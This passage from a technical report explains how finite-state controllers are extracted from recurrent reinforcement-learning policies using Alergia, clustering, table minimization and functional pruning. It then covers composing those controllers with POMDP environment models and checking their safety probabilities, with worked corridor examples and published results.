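Alergia first arranges the trajectories in a prefix tree, where trajectories with the same beginning share a path. Each node stands for one sequence of observations and actions, and each branch carries the number of trajectories that took it. The algorithm then builds a set of accepted nodes, starting with the root. It compares the children of accepted nodes, one by one, with the nodes already accepted. If a child is compatible with an accepted node, Alergia redirects the child's incoming branch to that node and adds the counts below the child to the matching counts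 there. Otherwise it accepts the child as a new memory node. When no children are left, it divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities.

Two nodes are compatible if their action frequencies do not differ significantly for any observation, and if the same is true of every pair of nodes reached from them by the same observations and actions.

Suppose a network for the corridor usually turns the right way, and the recordings contain these turns at the junction:

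| History before the junction | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|
| L, corridor | 9 | 1 |
| L, corridor, corridor | 4 | 1 |
| R, corridor | 2 | 8 |

Hudák and colleagues compare frequencies with a χ² test of homogeneity. For "L, corridor" and "R, corridor", the test pools the counts, which gives 11 left turns and 9 right turns. If the network behaved the same way after both histories, one would expect 5.5 left turns and 4.5 right turns from each. Each of the four counts is off by 3.5. The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected:

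χ² = 2 × 3.5² / 5.5 + 2 × 3.5² / 4.5 ≈ 9.9

When there is no real difference, a statistic of this kind exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, Alergia keeps the two nodes apart. For "L, corridor" and "L, corridor, corridor" the statistic is only 0.3, so if their successors also pass, Alergia merges them. The merged node has 13 left turns and 2 right turns, an estimated probability of 0.87 for turning left. (With counts this small, the threshold is only approximate.)

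The merge also turns a branch of the tree into a loop. After "L, corridor", another "corridor" now leads back to the same node, so the controller can handle a corridor longer than any in the recordings.

The algorithm needs to compare successors to tell the nodes "L" and "R" apart. After either sign, the next observation is "corridor" and the next action is forward, so the two nodes have identical immediate action frequencies. The algorithm finds them incompatible only when it reaches the junction.

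Mao and colleagues used a different test, based on Hoeffding's inequality. It treats two frequencies *f*₁/*n*₁ and *f*₂/*n*₂ as equal if they differ by less than

(√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) × √(½ ln(2/ε))

where a smaller ε makes merging easier. With ε = 0.05 and ten turns from each node, the bound is 0.86. The left-turn frequencies after "L, corridor" and "R, corridor" are 0.9 and 0.2, which differ by 0.7, so this test would merge the nodes and the controller would forget the sign. With seven or fewer turns from each, the bound is above 1 and no result could keep them apart. Hudák and colleagues give better separation of memory nodes as their reason for switching to χ² tests, and accept slightly larger controllers in return.

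Both tests merge nodes unless the data show a difference. A history that occurs only a few times may therefore end up in the same node as a common one, even if the network behaves quite differently after the two. This matters particularly for safety because the histories that lead to an accident may well be rare.

The prefix tree also splits the data across more branches than necessary. In the networks of Hudák and colleagues, the hidden state depends on past observations but not on past actions. Two histories with the same observations but different actions therefore lead to the same hidden state, yet they are on different branches, and Alergia must infer from the counts that they are equivalent. Hudák and colleagues say they developed the SIG because automata learning typically struggles with large action and observation spaces.

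Testing later candidates on the merged counts could reduce the problem. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) advises against this because samples pooled after passing a test are no longer independent, which undermines the theory behind the next test. In the paper's experiments, the choice made little difference.

### When Alergia converges

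Hudák and colleagues state that Alergia is guaranteed to converge to the finite-state controller that underlies the recurrent policy, if there is one, as the amount of data grows without limit. To underlie the policy, a controller must give the same action probabilities as the network after every history. The guarantee in the 2012 paper by Mao and colleagues also requires that the current state, input and output together determine the next state, that every input keeps occurring, and that the recordings have no maximum length.

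Mao and colleagues' experiments with a simulated slot machine show how much the condition matters. The player chooses which of three reels to spin. Alergia learned a model from 23,246 recorded games, and it had 437 states, the same number as the true machine. The researchers then put two kinds of bar on one reel, which looked the same but led to different odds, so the input and output no longer determined the next state. The learned models still gave good estimates of the overall chances of winning each prize. But in one situation with two bars showing, they gave a probability between 0.03 and 0.07 of getting a third, when the true probability was 0.30.

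A recurrent policy can also fail the condition in another way. Suppose a corridor network turns left with probability 0.95 after one "corridor", 0.951 after two, and slightly more after each further one, without ever reaching 0.96. The network behaves slightly differently after each of these histories, so no finite controller matches it exactly. Larger samples reveal more of these differences, so adding data will tend to keep enlarging the learned machine instead of making it converge.

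A network on a computer has finitely many hidden states, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The LSTM that Hudák and colleagues train has 32 cells and carries 64 numbers from step to step. At 32 bits each, these numbers have 2^2048 possible combinations, so a guarantee that relied only on the number of states being finite would be useless in practice.

### Differences in design

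| Method | Number of nodes | Random node updates | What it needs from the policy | Convergence guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level bottleneck | at most 3^*B* | no | hidden states | none |
| k-means++ | at most a chosen *k* | no | hidden states | none |
| SIG | at most a chosen *k* | yes | observations and actions | none |
| Alergia | depends on the data and the test | only through the action | observations and actions | yes, if a finite controller underlies the policy |

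Alergia merges nodes so that each combination of node, observation and action leads to a single next node. The update is therefore random only because the action is, which explains Alergia's entry on random updates.

Alergia gives the least control over model size. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes that the user cannot choose the model's size, and reports having to adjust the test parameter until Alergia produced a model of the desired size. Mao and colleagues instead searched for the ε that gave the best balance between fit and size. Hudák and colleagues did not adjust Alergia's settings, and in the worst case the controllers it produced took six times as long to verify as those from the SIG.

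The SIG and Alergia need only observations and actions, so an engineer can apply them to any policy that can be run, whatever its architecture. However, they learn nothing about the policy beyond what the recordings contain. If an observation never occurred at a certain node, Alergia has no counts for it. The SIG still produces an output, but it does so by its own generalization, which may not resemble the policy's. Galesloot and colleagues can instead feed the original network the centre of the cluster and the missing observation. The output then comes from the policy's own network, although the centre is an average, and the network may never have computed that exact hidden state.

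Three of the methods have no convergence guarantee, so only measurement can show how closely their controllers follow the network. In practice the same is true of Alergia, since there is usually no way to tell whether a finite controller of manageable size underlies a trained policy. The missing guarantee does not weaken a later model check, because the checker computes the probabilities of whatever controller it receives.

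## Building, minimizing and pruning the machine

A model checker needs the controller as an explicit table that gives an action and a next node for each pair of node and observation. A network with discrete memory computes these entries one at a time as it runs. An engineer can build the table by recording the entries that occur in simulated runs or by querying the network on every possible pair. A recorded table usually has gaps, and the standard method for shrinking a table lets each gap be filled with any value, so the shrunken machine can behave differently from the network.

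### Recording and querying

Koul and colleagues run the discretized network and record the previous node, the observation code, the next node and the action at every step. If *p* nodes and *q* observation codes occur, the resulting table has *p* rows and *q* columns. Each recorded step fills an empty cell or repeats one already filled.

Suppose a corridor network always turns the right way and has four nodes. It uses A and B after the sign L, and C and D after the sign R. One of its units happens to flip at every step, so the network alternates between the two nodes of a pair as it walks. It starts in A. An engineer records four runs, two that show L and then one or three corridor observations, and two that show R and then two or four. In Mealy form, they give this table:

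| Node | L | R | corridor | junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | forward, A | forward, C | forward, B | |
| B | | | forward, A | turn left |
| C | | | forward, D | turn right |
| D | | | forward, C | |

Eight of the 16 cells are empty. Six are harmless, because a sign never appears after the first step. The other two are the junction cells for node A, where the network arrives after L and an even number of corridor observations, and for node D, where it arrives after R and an odd number. Half of all new runs will end at one of these two cells, where the table has no action.

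The engineer fills both by querying the network with every combination of node code and observation. This takes 16 passes here and shows that the network turns left from A and right from D. Hudák and colleagues build their tables this way, as do Galesloot and colleagues. If a query leads to a code that has no row yet, the engineer adds one and queries it too. The process must end because there are finitely many codes, but it could take very long with a wide three-level bottleneck.

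This works only if the engineer can list every possible observation, which nobody can do for Atari frames. The observation autoencoder reduces frames to a finite set of codes, but a 100-unit bottleneck allows 3^100 of them, about 5 × 10^47. The engineer could instead query every visited node on only the observation codes that have occurred. For one of the Breakout machines of Danesh and colleagues, with 1,659 nodes and 1,608 observation codes, that would take about 2.7 million passes, which is feasible. However, a new frame may produce a code that has no column in the table, so the table still isn't closed.

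Recorded tables for such games are almost entirely empty. The table for the Boxing chain has 1,274 nodes and 1,270 observation codes, or 1.6 million cells, and the chain fills roughly one cell per row.

Carr and colleagues mix the two approaches. They query the output layer for the action distribution at every node and observation, but they take the node updates from simulated runs and store them in a table indexed by node, action and next observation. The resulting controller always has an action to take, but it may have no next node.

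### When one cell has two successors

In the recordings, the same node, observation and action may also lead to different next nodes. This can happen if part of the network's memory bypasses the bottleneck, or if each node is a cluster of different hidden states.

One remedy is to make the node update random, with probabilities taken from the recorded frequencies. This gets the averages right but loses the information that determined the successor. Suppose half of the hidden states in a cluster come from sign L and always lead to node X, and the other half come from sign R and always lead to node Y. The random controller moves to X or Y with equal probability, regardless of the sign. Galesloot and colleagues instead compute the successor from the cluster's centre, which always gives a single successor but hides the fact that hidden states in the cluster lead to different nodes.

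Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, use conflicts to find the right cluster size. They train small recurrent networks to carry out procedures such as long addition by reading, writing and moving on a grid. To extract a machine, they:

1. link any two recorded hidden states that lie within a distance ε of each other, and make each connected group a node;
2. merge the successors whenever one node and observation lead to several nodes, and repeat until every successor is unique;
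3. halve ε and start again if the merging produces an inconsistency.

In the corridor, merging X and Y would produce a node that calls for both a left and a right turn at the junction, so the procedure would try again with smaller clusters. For a small enough ε, it produces a deterministic machine that reproduces the recorded runs. Transitions that never occurred in those runs stay undefined. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs, which suggests but doesn't prove that few transitions were missing.

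### Minimizing a table with gaps

Most extracted machines have more nodes than they need. If the table is complete, an efficient algorithm can find the unique smallest machine by merging all nodes that behave alike. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues note in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that finding the smallest machine is NP-complete when the table has gaps, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

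Koul and colleagues merge compatible nodes, using a method that Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger published in 1959 for designing circuits. IIT Kharagpur's lecture notes *FSM minimisation* define two nodes as compatible if they never give different outputs on an input sequence that the transition table defines from both, so an empty cell cannot cause a conflict.

The method starts by comparing every pair of nodes. A pair is incompatible if some observation gives different actions. Otherwise, the engineer writes down the pairs of next nodes to which each observation leads, since those must be compatible too. If one of them turns out to be incompatible, so is the pair that led to it. For the recorded corridor table, the comparison gives:

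| Pair | Different actions? | Pair after "corridor" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | no | A, B | compatible |
| A, C | no | B, D | compatible |
| A, D | no | B, C | incompatible |
| B, C | yes, at the junction | A, D | incompatible |
| B, D | no | A, C | compatible |
| C, D | no | C, D | compatible |

Minimization is hard when the machine has gaps, because node A can be compatible with both B and C while B and C are incompatible with each other. Compatible nodes therefore don't always fall into separate groups, and merging A with one node may rule out merging it with the other. Sometimes the smallest machine needs copies of a node in two groups. In one example from IIT Kharagpur, six nodes reduce to three only if one of them belongs to two groups.

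The engineer then looks for the smallest collection of groups that meets two conditions. Every node must belong to at least one group, and for each observation, all the successors of a group must lie together in some group. This search used to involve trial and error. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, automated the comparisons, but the user still had to propose groups at a typewriter, and the program checked whether they worked. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the method on support equipment for a Mariner spacecraft computer.

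One group is not enough for the corridor, because B and C conflict. Two collections of two groups meet both conditions:

- {A, B} and {C, D}. The merged machine remembers the sign. It is the two-node controller from the start of this report.
- {A, C} and {B, D}. The merged machine switches nodes at every "corridor". It turns left after an odd number of corridor observations and right after an even number, whichever sign it saw.

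Both machines have two nodes and reproduce all four recorded runs, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. On new runs, the machine that remembers the sign always reaches the goal, while the counting machine reaches it half the time. If the engineer had filled the two missing junction cells by querying the network, A and C would conflict at the junction, as would B and D, leaving only the correct machine.

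Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have identical transitions. In the counting machine, L and R both lead from the start node back to itself with the action "forward", so they become one observation. In the correct machine they lead to different nodes and stay separate. In Blind, the Mode Counter task where observations carry no information, six or eight observation codes became one, which correctly shows that the policy only counts. But the merger of L and R is misleading, because an engineer who had only the counting machine would wrongly conclude that the corridor network ignores the sign.

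In only four runs, the recordings happened to pair L with odd counts and R with even ones. The probability of this is 1/16 for four runs and about one in a million for twenty. But real tables have many more cells to fill, and the recordings may visit most nodes only a few times.

### What minimization preserves

The minimized machine is guaranteed to take the same actions as the original on every observation sequence that the original table defines from its start node. Once a sequence reaches an empty cell, the definition that Renkin and colleagues use allows the minimized machine to take any action from that step onward.

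The covered sequences include some that no run contained in full. For example, the corridor recordings have no run with L and five corridor observations, but they contain every step of such a run, so both minimized machines must turn left at its end. If the table is complete, the guarantee covers every sequence, and all reachability probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if the environment can never reach the empty cells.

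Minimization can merge nodes that a person would interpret differently. Danesh and colleagues show Pong frames from quite different moments of play that all lead to the same node of a minimized machine. In Boxing, a single node handles frames in which the agent is landing a punch, taking one, or standing at a distance.

Boxing also shows how the gaps cause this. Danesh and colleagues call a node a decision point if the next node depends on the observation. The original Boxing machine had no decision points, but after minimization all 19 of its nodes were decision points. Almost every step in the original chain has its own observation code, so two steps with the same action rarely have filled cells in the same column. The method can therefore merge them even if they are hundreds of steps apart. The observation then determines which part of the chain follows the merged node.

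The same effect is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from minimized machines. Koul and colleagues reduced a Pong policy to three nodes, one for each action. They found that the observation alone determined the next node and concluded that the policy needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues found that a Pong policy can instead work without observations. These findings can both be true, since in a deterministic game the current frame and the number of steps so far may carry the same information. Neither result describes how the network itself chooses its actions.

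### Functional pruning

Danesh and colleagues used the original machines because minimization had hidden so much. They first simplified the diagrams without changing behavior, for example by drawing a long unbranched sequence as a single arrow. One Pong machine with 384 nodes then had a single decision point. It reached this point once per round and then entered one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops were nearly identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the machine branched on that difference.

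They test whether such a branch matters by removing it and measuring the score, which they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they go through the branches from least used to most used. Whenever the machine would have taken the removed branch, it takes the most common one instead. They restore the branch only if the score falls by more than a set tolerance. Unlike minimization, pruning is meant to change the machine's behavior while preserving its score.

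On all seven deterministic Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The pruned policies play a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. Some of the original machines had many decision points, including 102 in one for Space Invaders. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with policies trained by R2D2, a different learning algorithm, even though these scored far higher on several games. A deterministic game always has a fixed sequence that works as well as any policy, but it was surprising that the trained policies already contained such sequences.

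The three control tasks vary from run to run, and some decision points remained in them. The table shows selected results from Danesh and colleagues.

| Task | Original nodes | Decision points, original | Decision points, pruned | Minimized nodes | Score: original / pruned / minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
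| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1 / −80.7 / −80 |
| Lunar Lander, 32 feature units | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 180.4 / 172.2 / 165 |
| Lunar Lander, 64 feature units | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 / 197.3 / 147 |

On CartPole, pruning left a rule that a person can follow. The machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity becomes positive, then switches to pushing right. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, 184 and 230 decision points remained, so the policies depend on their observations.

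Pruning a machine before a safety check is risky. Branches are tested for removal starting with the least used, and judged by their effect on the average score. A branch that prevents a rare accident may be seldom used and have almost no effect on that average. The pruned machine is also a different policy from the original, so checking one does not show whether the other is safe.

Danesh and colleagues report less success on stochastic versions of the Atari games. Node sequences from different episodes overlapped a little, but most nodes occurred in only one episode. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the discretization may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many fixed action patterns and match each new situation to the nearest one. In either case, each new run adds rows to the table, so recording more runs may never fill it.

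### Why the minimized Lunar Lander machines scored lower

The two Lunar Lander machines' scores fell after minimization, from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147, even though minimization is supposed to preserve behavior. Danesh and colleagues do not explain the drop.

Missing table entries are a likely cause of Lunar Lander's lower score after minimization, though this is an inference. Deterministic Atari runs repeat the recorded ones, so the minimized machine never reaches an empty cell, and its score was unchanged in all seven games. Lunar Lander runs differ each time. The first of its tables has 1.6 million cells, and a new run can easily reach one that the recordings never filled. The minimized machine then follows whatever transition the merging put in that cell, as the counting machine did in the corridor. Acrobot runs also vary, and its score fell by a few points. CartPole's score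 did not fall, but its table has only 126 cells, so the recordings probably covered most of the cells the machine would reach.

The unminimized tables have the same gaps, so this explanation holds only if the original machines handled them better, perhaps because the network was still available to compute the missing step. Some of the drop could also be due to a mistake in the minimization code or to chance, since the published scores have no error bars. One test would be to log every originally empty cell that the minimized machine uses, then compare its scores on runs with and without such cells. If the gaps cause the drop, the runs without them should score as well as the original machine does from the same starts.

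## Composing the controller with a model of the environment

How often the agent ends up in the trap depends on both the controller's table and the observations the environment produces, which depend in turn on the agent's actions. The engineer therefore composes the controller with a model of the environment. Each state of the composed model is a pair (*s*, *n*) of an environment state and a memory node.

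The model has to track both the controller's node and the environment's state because the same node can occur with different states. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees only the color of its grid cell. It has to move right three times and then go up and down between two safe cells. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot's four-node controller counts attempted moves, not successful ones, so the probability that all three moves have succeeded by the time it turns is only 0.9³, or about 0.73. Since the node doesn't determine the robot's position and the position doesn't determine its next action, the model needs both to give the probabilities of everything that can happen next.

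### The transition probabilities

In state *s* the agent observes *z* = O(*s*). As before, let α(*a* | *n*, *z*) be the probability that the controller takes action *a*, and δ(*n′* | *n*, *z*) the probability that it moves to node *n′*. The composed model then moves from (*s*, *n*) to (*s′*, *n′*) with probability

T(*s′*, *n′* | *s*, *n*) = δ(*n′* | *n*, *z*) Σ_*a* α(*a* | *n*, *z*) T(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

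Hudák and colleagues give the same formula, but write η for the node update and δ for the action rule. The sum averages the environment's response over the actions the controller might take. The node update can stay outside the sum because this kind of controller draws its action and next node independently.

In a controller from Alergia, the next node depends on the action, so the update has to go inside the sum over actions as δ(*n′* | *n*, *z*, *a*). Suppose a controller either goes left and stores "left" or goes right and stores "right", each with probability 1/2. With the update outside the sum, the composed model would wrongly assign probability 1/4 to going left and storing "right".

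Timing matters too. The formula uses the current observation for both the action and the node update. The controllers that Carr and colleagues extract update on the next observation instead, so δ has to read O(*s′*). Mixing up the two conventions can make a correct controller look bad. If the corridor controller starts at "left" and the composed model updates it on the next observation, the sign never enters its memory, because the first update already uses "corridor". The controller stays at "left", and the composed model has a trap probability of 1/2. (A controller that really does update on the next observation needs a starting node that depends on the first one.)

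### The corridor in full

The corridor has eight environment states, so the two-node controller that remembers the sign gives 16 pairs. Let "left" be its initial node, and let the goal and the trap keep both the state and the node unchanged. At (corridor L, left), for example, the controller always walks forward and stays at "left", while the environment keeps the agent in the corridor or takes it to the junction with probability 1/2 each. Applying the formula from the two starting pairs onward gives the following model:

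| Current pair | Next pair and probability |
|---|---|
| sign L, left (start, 1/2) | corridor L, left: 1 |
| sign R, left (start, 1/2) | corridor R, right: 1 |
| corridor L, left | corridor L, left: 1/2; junction L, left: 1/2 |
| corridor R, right | corridor R, right: 1/2; junction R, right: 1/2 |
| junction L, left | goal, left: 1 |
| junction R, right | goal, right: 1 |
| goal, left | goal, left: 1 |
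| goal, right | goal, right: 1 |

No run can reach the other eight pairs. They include both pairs that contain the trap, so the probability of reaching the trap is exactly 0, however long the agent stays in the corridor. The pair (corridor R, left) would lead to the trap, but it is also unreachable.

With one node, the pairs are simply the eight environment states. Suppose the controller turns left at the junction with probability *q*. It enters the trap with probability 1 − *q* after L and *q* after R, so the overall trap probability is

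½(1 − *q*) + ½*q* = ½

for every *q*. Turning at random does not help.

A second node doesn't help either if it stores the wrong information. The counting machine from the previous section has two nodes and turns left after an odd number of corridor observations, which happens with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. It therefore enters the trap in 1/3 of the runs that begin with L and 2/3 of those that begin with R, so its overall probability of entering the trap is again 1/2. The recorded runs did not reveal this fault.

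Sometimes memory is useful for tracking the agent's own actions. Carr and colleagues give an example with five states, three of which look alike to the agent. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3, while a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the required probability of at least 0.9.

### Why memoryless policies are easier

A policy without memory needs no extraction, because the network itself can supply an action for each environment state. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used this approach to check a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Starting from the initial state, the program runs the network to get an action and adds every state to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The full decision process had 1,684,220 states.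 The chain built to check whether the bank runs out of stock had only 5,209, because the network's actions never lead to most of the others.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply the same procedure to language models. Their program describes each reachable state in a prompt and converts the reply into an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The verification result applies to the language model together with the prompt and the code that interprets the reply.

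With a recurrent network, the program would have to explore pairs (*s*, *h*) of an environment state and a hidden state. In the corridor, the pair (corridor L, *h*₁) leads to (corridor L, *h*₂), then to (corridor L, *h*₃), and the program may keep finding new pairs forever. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that, in general, a policy that depends on the whole history produces an infinite Markov chain over pairs of state and history. With a finite controller, the chain is finite, and a model checker can analyze it in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller.

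Once the network's memory is discrete, the procedure for memoryless policies works again. The program can fill in the controller's table by querying the network at each reachable pair (*s*, *n*). For the four-node corridor network of the previous section, it would need 10 queries instead of 16, and those 10 would fill both gaps at the junction. An engineer who has both the network and a finite environment model therefore has little reason to leave gaps in the table.

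### Missing entries and other open choices

The composed model is a Markov chain if the controller's table is complete and the environment has a known probability for every outcome. It is a decision process if the environment includes choices without known probabilities, such as the moves of another vehicle, or if the engineer deliberately leaves part of the controller unspecified. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed the node updates by hand and composed them with the POMDP, but left out the action rule. This gives a larger POMDP, and any policy for it that uses only the current node and observation supplies the missing action rule.

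The composed model can leave gaps in an extracted table open in the same way. Where the table has no action, the model allows every available action, and where the table has no next node, the model allows every node. A model checker can then compute the highest and lowest trap probabilities over all ways of making these choices. Every completion of the table is one such way, so its trap probability lies within these bounds.

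Suppose the two-node corridor controller has no entry for node "left" at the junction. Half of all runs begin with R and still reach the goal. The other half arrive at (junction L, left), where the model now allows both turns. The trap probability ranges from 0, if the agent always turns left there, to 1/2, if it always turns right.

The recorded four-node table has two gaps that matter, and half of all runs reach one of them, so the table's range is also 0 to 1/2. The two machines that minimization produced from this table are at opposite ends of this range because the machine that remembers the sign fills both gaps in the best possible way and the counting machine fills both in the worst.

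If the upper bound is below the permitted probability, the controller meets the safety requirement however the engineer fills the gaps. To cover moves to memory codes that never occurred in the recordings, the engineer can add one extra node that allows every action. Gaps that no run can reach do not affect the bounds. Before building their controllers, Chakraborty and colleagues mark the entry for any history that the POMDP cannot produce as "don't care".

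The bounds can be very loose, because the open choices may depend on the environment state, which a real controller cannot observe. If the one-node corridor controller's action at the junction is left open, the decision process can turn correctly at both junctions or wrongly at both, so the bounds on the trap probability are 0 and 1. Yet every actual completion of the controller has a trap probability of exactly 1/2.

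### Several possible environments

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced hidden-model POMDPs, the finite families of candidate environments mentioned earlier. The members may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards, and the true one stays the same for the whole run. Composing a controller with the family gives one Markov chain for each member. The controller's robust value is its value in the worst of these chains.

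In one example, an agent crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. Each controller computed for a single place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is moved to at least one of the other two places. A two-node controller optimized for all three places has a collision probability of at most about 2 percent in each.

The simplest way to find the worst member is to build and check every chain, but this soon becomes impractical, since one benchmark has about 131,000 members. The members are therefore merged into one model, which stores an action only once if it has the same outcomes and reward in several members. Where members differ, the model first moves to an intermediate state (*s*, *n*, *a*), which records the chosen action, and then leaves open which member's version of that action applies. The merged model is a decision process, and a tool called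 PAYNT searches it for the worst member.

A search has to ensure that all the choices in this decision process come from the same member. Suppose the corridor has a second version with the sides swapped, so that L calls for a right turn. A controller that always turns left enters the trap half the time in either version. However, the merged model can use the swapped version after L and the original after R, so the agent always enters the trap. Free choice therefore gives an upper bound of 1 on the probability of entering the trap, although the true worst case is 1/2. The search can still use such bounds to skip a group of members if the group's bound is no worse than the result for a member already checked. Otherwise, it can split the group and compute tighter bounds.

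A robust POMDP allows infinitely many environments, usually by giving an interval for each transition probability. In their work on pessimistic planning, Galesloot and colleagues use an aircraft model in which a pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Composing a controller with a robust POMDP gives a Markov chain with intervals for its transition probabilities. To evaluate this chain, Galesloot and colleagues choose the worst probabilities within the intervals at each pair of controller and environment states, based on the current values of the pairs that can follow. They repeat this until the values converge.

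This procedure can overstate the danger because it may give the same state and action different probabilities at different memory nodes. For the counting machine, suppose the agent leaves the corridor at each step with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which may differ between the two sides. If the probability on each side must stay fixed, the worst trap probability is about 0.54, which occurs when the agent exits slowly after L and quickly after R. If the exit probability can also depend on the machine's node, it can be higher whenever the count calls for the wrong turn, and the worst trap probability rises to about 0.63.

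The computed value is therefore a conservative bound. To get one concrete environment for further training, Galesloot and colleagues solve a linear program that chooses one probability for each transition to make the controller's outcome as bad as possible. They call this a heuristic because it relies on values from the exaggerated version. An engineer can also approximate a robust POMDP with a hidden-model POMDP that includes finitely many values from each interval, but each uncertain probability multiplies the number of models it contains.

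### The size of the composed model

A controller with |N| nodes and an environment with |S| states give at most |S| × |N| state-node pairs. The largest single-POMDP benchmark that Hudák and colleagues use has about 520,000 states. Their three-node SIG controller for this benchmark gives at most 1.56 million pairs, and the five-node controller from Alergia gives at most 2.6 million.

Carr and colleagues report sizes for Navigation(10), in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle. The composed models use controllers with handmade node updates, not extracted ones.

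| Model | States |
|---|---|
| Environment alone | 49,060 |
| With a two-node controller | 475,053 |
| With an eight-node controller | 1,900,197 |

With both two and eight nodes, the composed model has 237,524 states per node plus 5, so going from two nodes to eight makes it about four times as large, as expected. The composed models for the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 grids also have exactly 5 extra states. But the two-node model is almost ten times as large as the environment alone, while counting pairs of nodes and environment states would give at most a factor of two. Each node therefore adds nearly five times the listed size of the environment. The paper does not explain why each node adds so many states. Its encoding probably uses several states for each pair, for instance to separate the choice of an action from its outcome.

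The whole procedure took 312 seconds on the 5 × 5 grid. Extracting the controller and building the composed model took 80 of those seconds, and checking the model took about 2. On the 40 × 40 grid, the procedure exceeded the time limit, which Carr and colleagues attribute mainly to the time needed to build and check a Markov chain with more than a million states.

### What the environment model must supply

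Engineers often write the environment model in the PRISM language, which describes a system by variables and by rules that change them with stated probabilities. The model has to be finite, which can require simplification. In the platelet model, daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, which has no maximum, so Gross cut it off at 20 units and rescaled the remaining probabilities. Each unit stands for four real pools of platelets, which limits the number of possible stock levels to 31.

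The transition probabilities also have to be known, at least up to a family or an interval. Reinforcement learning can do without them, since the agent only needs an environment to act in. Hudák and colleagues start with a complete model and generate their training simulator from it, so the network trains in the same environment that Storm later analyzes. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the composed model is exact only for the modeled environment, not the real one.

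The model has to produce the observations that the controller reads. A controller can be composed with any model that has the same observations and actions, so one controller can work with environments of different sizes. For their largest grids, Carr and colleagues trained the network on data from smaller grids with the same observations, then composed the extracted controller with the larger ones.

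This last requirement rules out most tasks with camera images. The model would need the probability of every possible image in every state, including the effects of lighting, dust and the background. A bottleneck on the image features, like the one Koul and colleagues used, would reduce the images to a finite set of codes, but the engineer would still have to use sample images to estimate the probability of each code in each state.

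Atari games fail for a different reason. The emulator is a complete and finite model that also draws the frames, but the console's 128 bytes of memory alone allow 2^1024 states. In a deterministic game with a deterministic controller, the composed model is a single path, so one simulated run covers all of it. With random variation, the number of reachable states quickly becomes too large to list. CartPole and Lunar Lander have continuous states, so an engineer would first have to divide positions and velocities into cells, and the resulting model would only approximate the original task.

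## Checking safety and reachability properties

If the composed model is a Markov chain, the model checker solves a system of linear equations to find the probability of entering the trap, with one equation for each pair of environment state and memory node. In this section, a "state" of the model means such a pair.

### Reachability in a Markov chain

Let *x*_*s* be the probability that a run from state *s* ever enters a target set, and P(*s′* | *s*) the chain's transition probabilities. Then

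- *x*_*s* = 1 if *s* is in the target set,
- *x*_*s* = 0 if no path leads from *s* to the target set,
- *x*_*s* = Σ_*s′* P(*s′* | *s*) *x*_*s′* otherwise.

The second rule is needed for states like the corridor's goal, which only leads back to itself. The third rule would give *x* = *x* there, which every number satisfies. The checker finds these states by searching the graph of transitions. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

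Extracted controllers often keep the network's action probabilities, so they may turn the wrong way occasionally. Suppose the two-node corridor controller does so with probability 0.012 at node "left" and 0.004 at node "right". With the trap as the target, the equations after sign L are

*x*_junction = 0.012 × 1 + 0.988 × 0 = 0.012

*x*_corridor = ½ *x*_corridor + ½ *x*_junction

The corridor's self-loop puts *x*_corridor on both sides of its equation. Subtracting ½ *x*_corridor from each side gives *x*_corridor = *x*_junction = 0.012. The length of the wait doesn't affect this probability, because this controller always keeps the sign in memory. After R the probability is 0.004, so the overall probability is 0.008.

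In the counting machine, the loop passes through two states. For runs that begin with L, let *a* be the trap probability when the number of corridor observations so far is odd, and *b* when it is even. The machine turns left, correctly, after an odd number, so

*a* = ½ × 0 + ½ *b* and *b* = ½ × 1 + ½ *a*

The solution is *a* = 1/3 and *b* = 2/3. The first corridor observation makes the count odd, so the answer is 1/3. This matches the earlier result but doesn't require an infinite sum.

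### Thresholds, deadlines and costs

In PRISM's property language, which Storm also accepts, an engineer writes the requirement that the agent enters the trap with probability at most 0.01 as

`P<=0.01 [ F "trap" ]`

F means "eventually". With `P=?` instead of `P<=0.01`, the model checker returns the probability itself. The controller above passes, since 0.008 is below 0.01. But 0.008 is an average over the two signs, and the controller would fail if the limit had to hold for each sign separately. To check that, the engineer can start the model from each sign state in turn.

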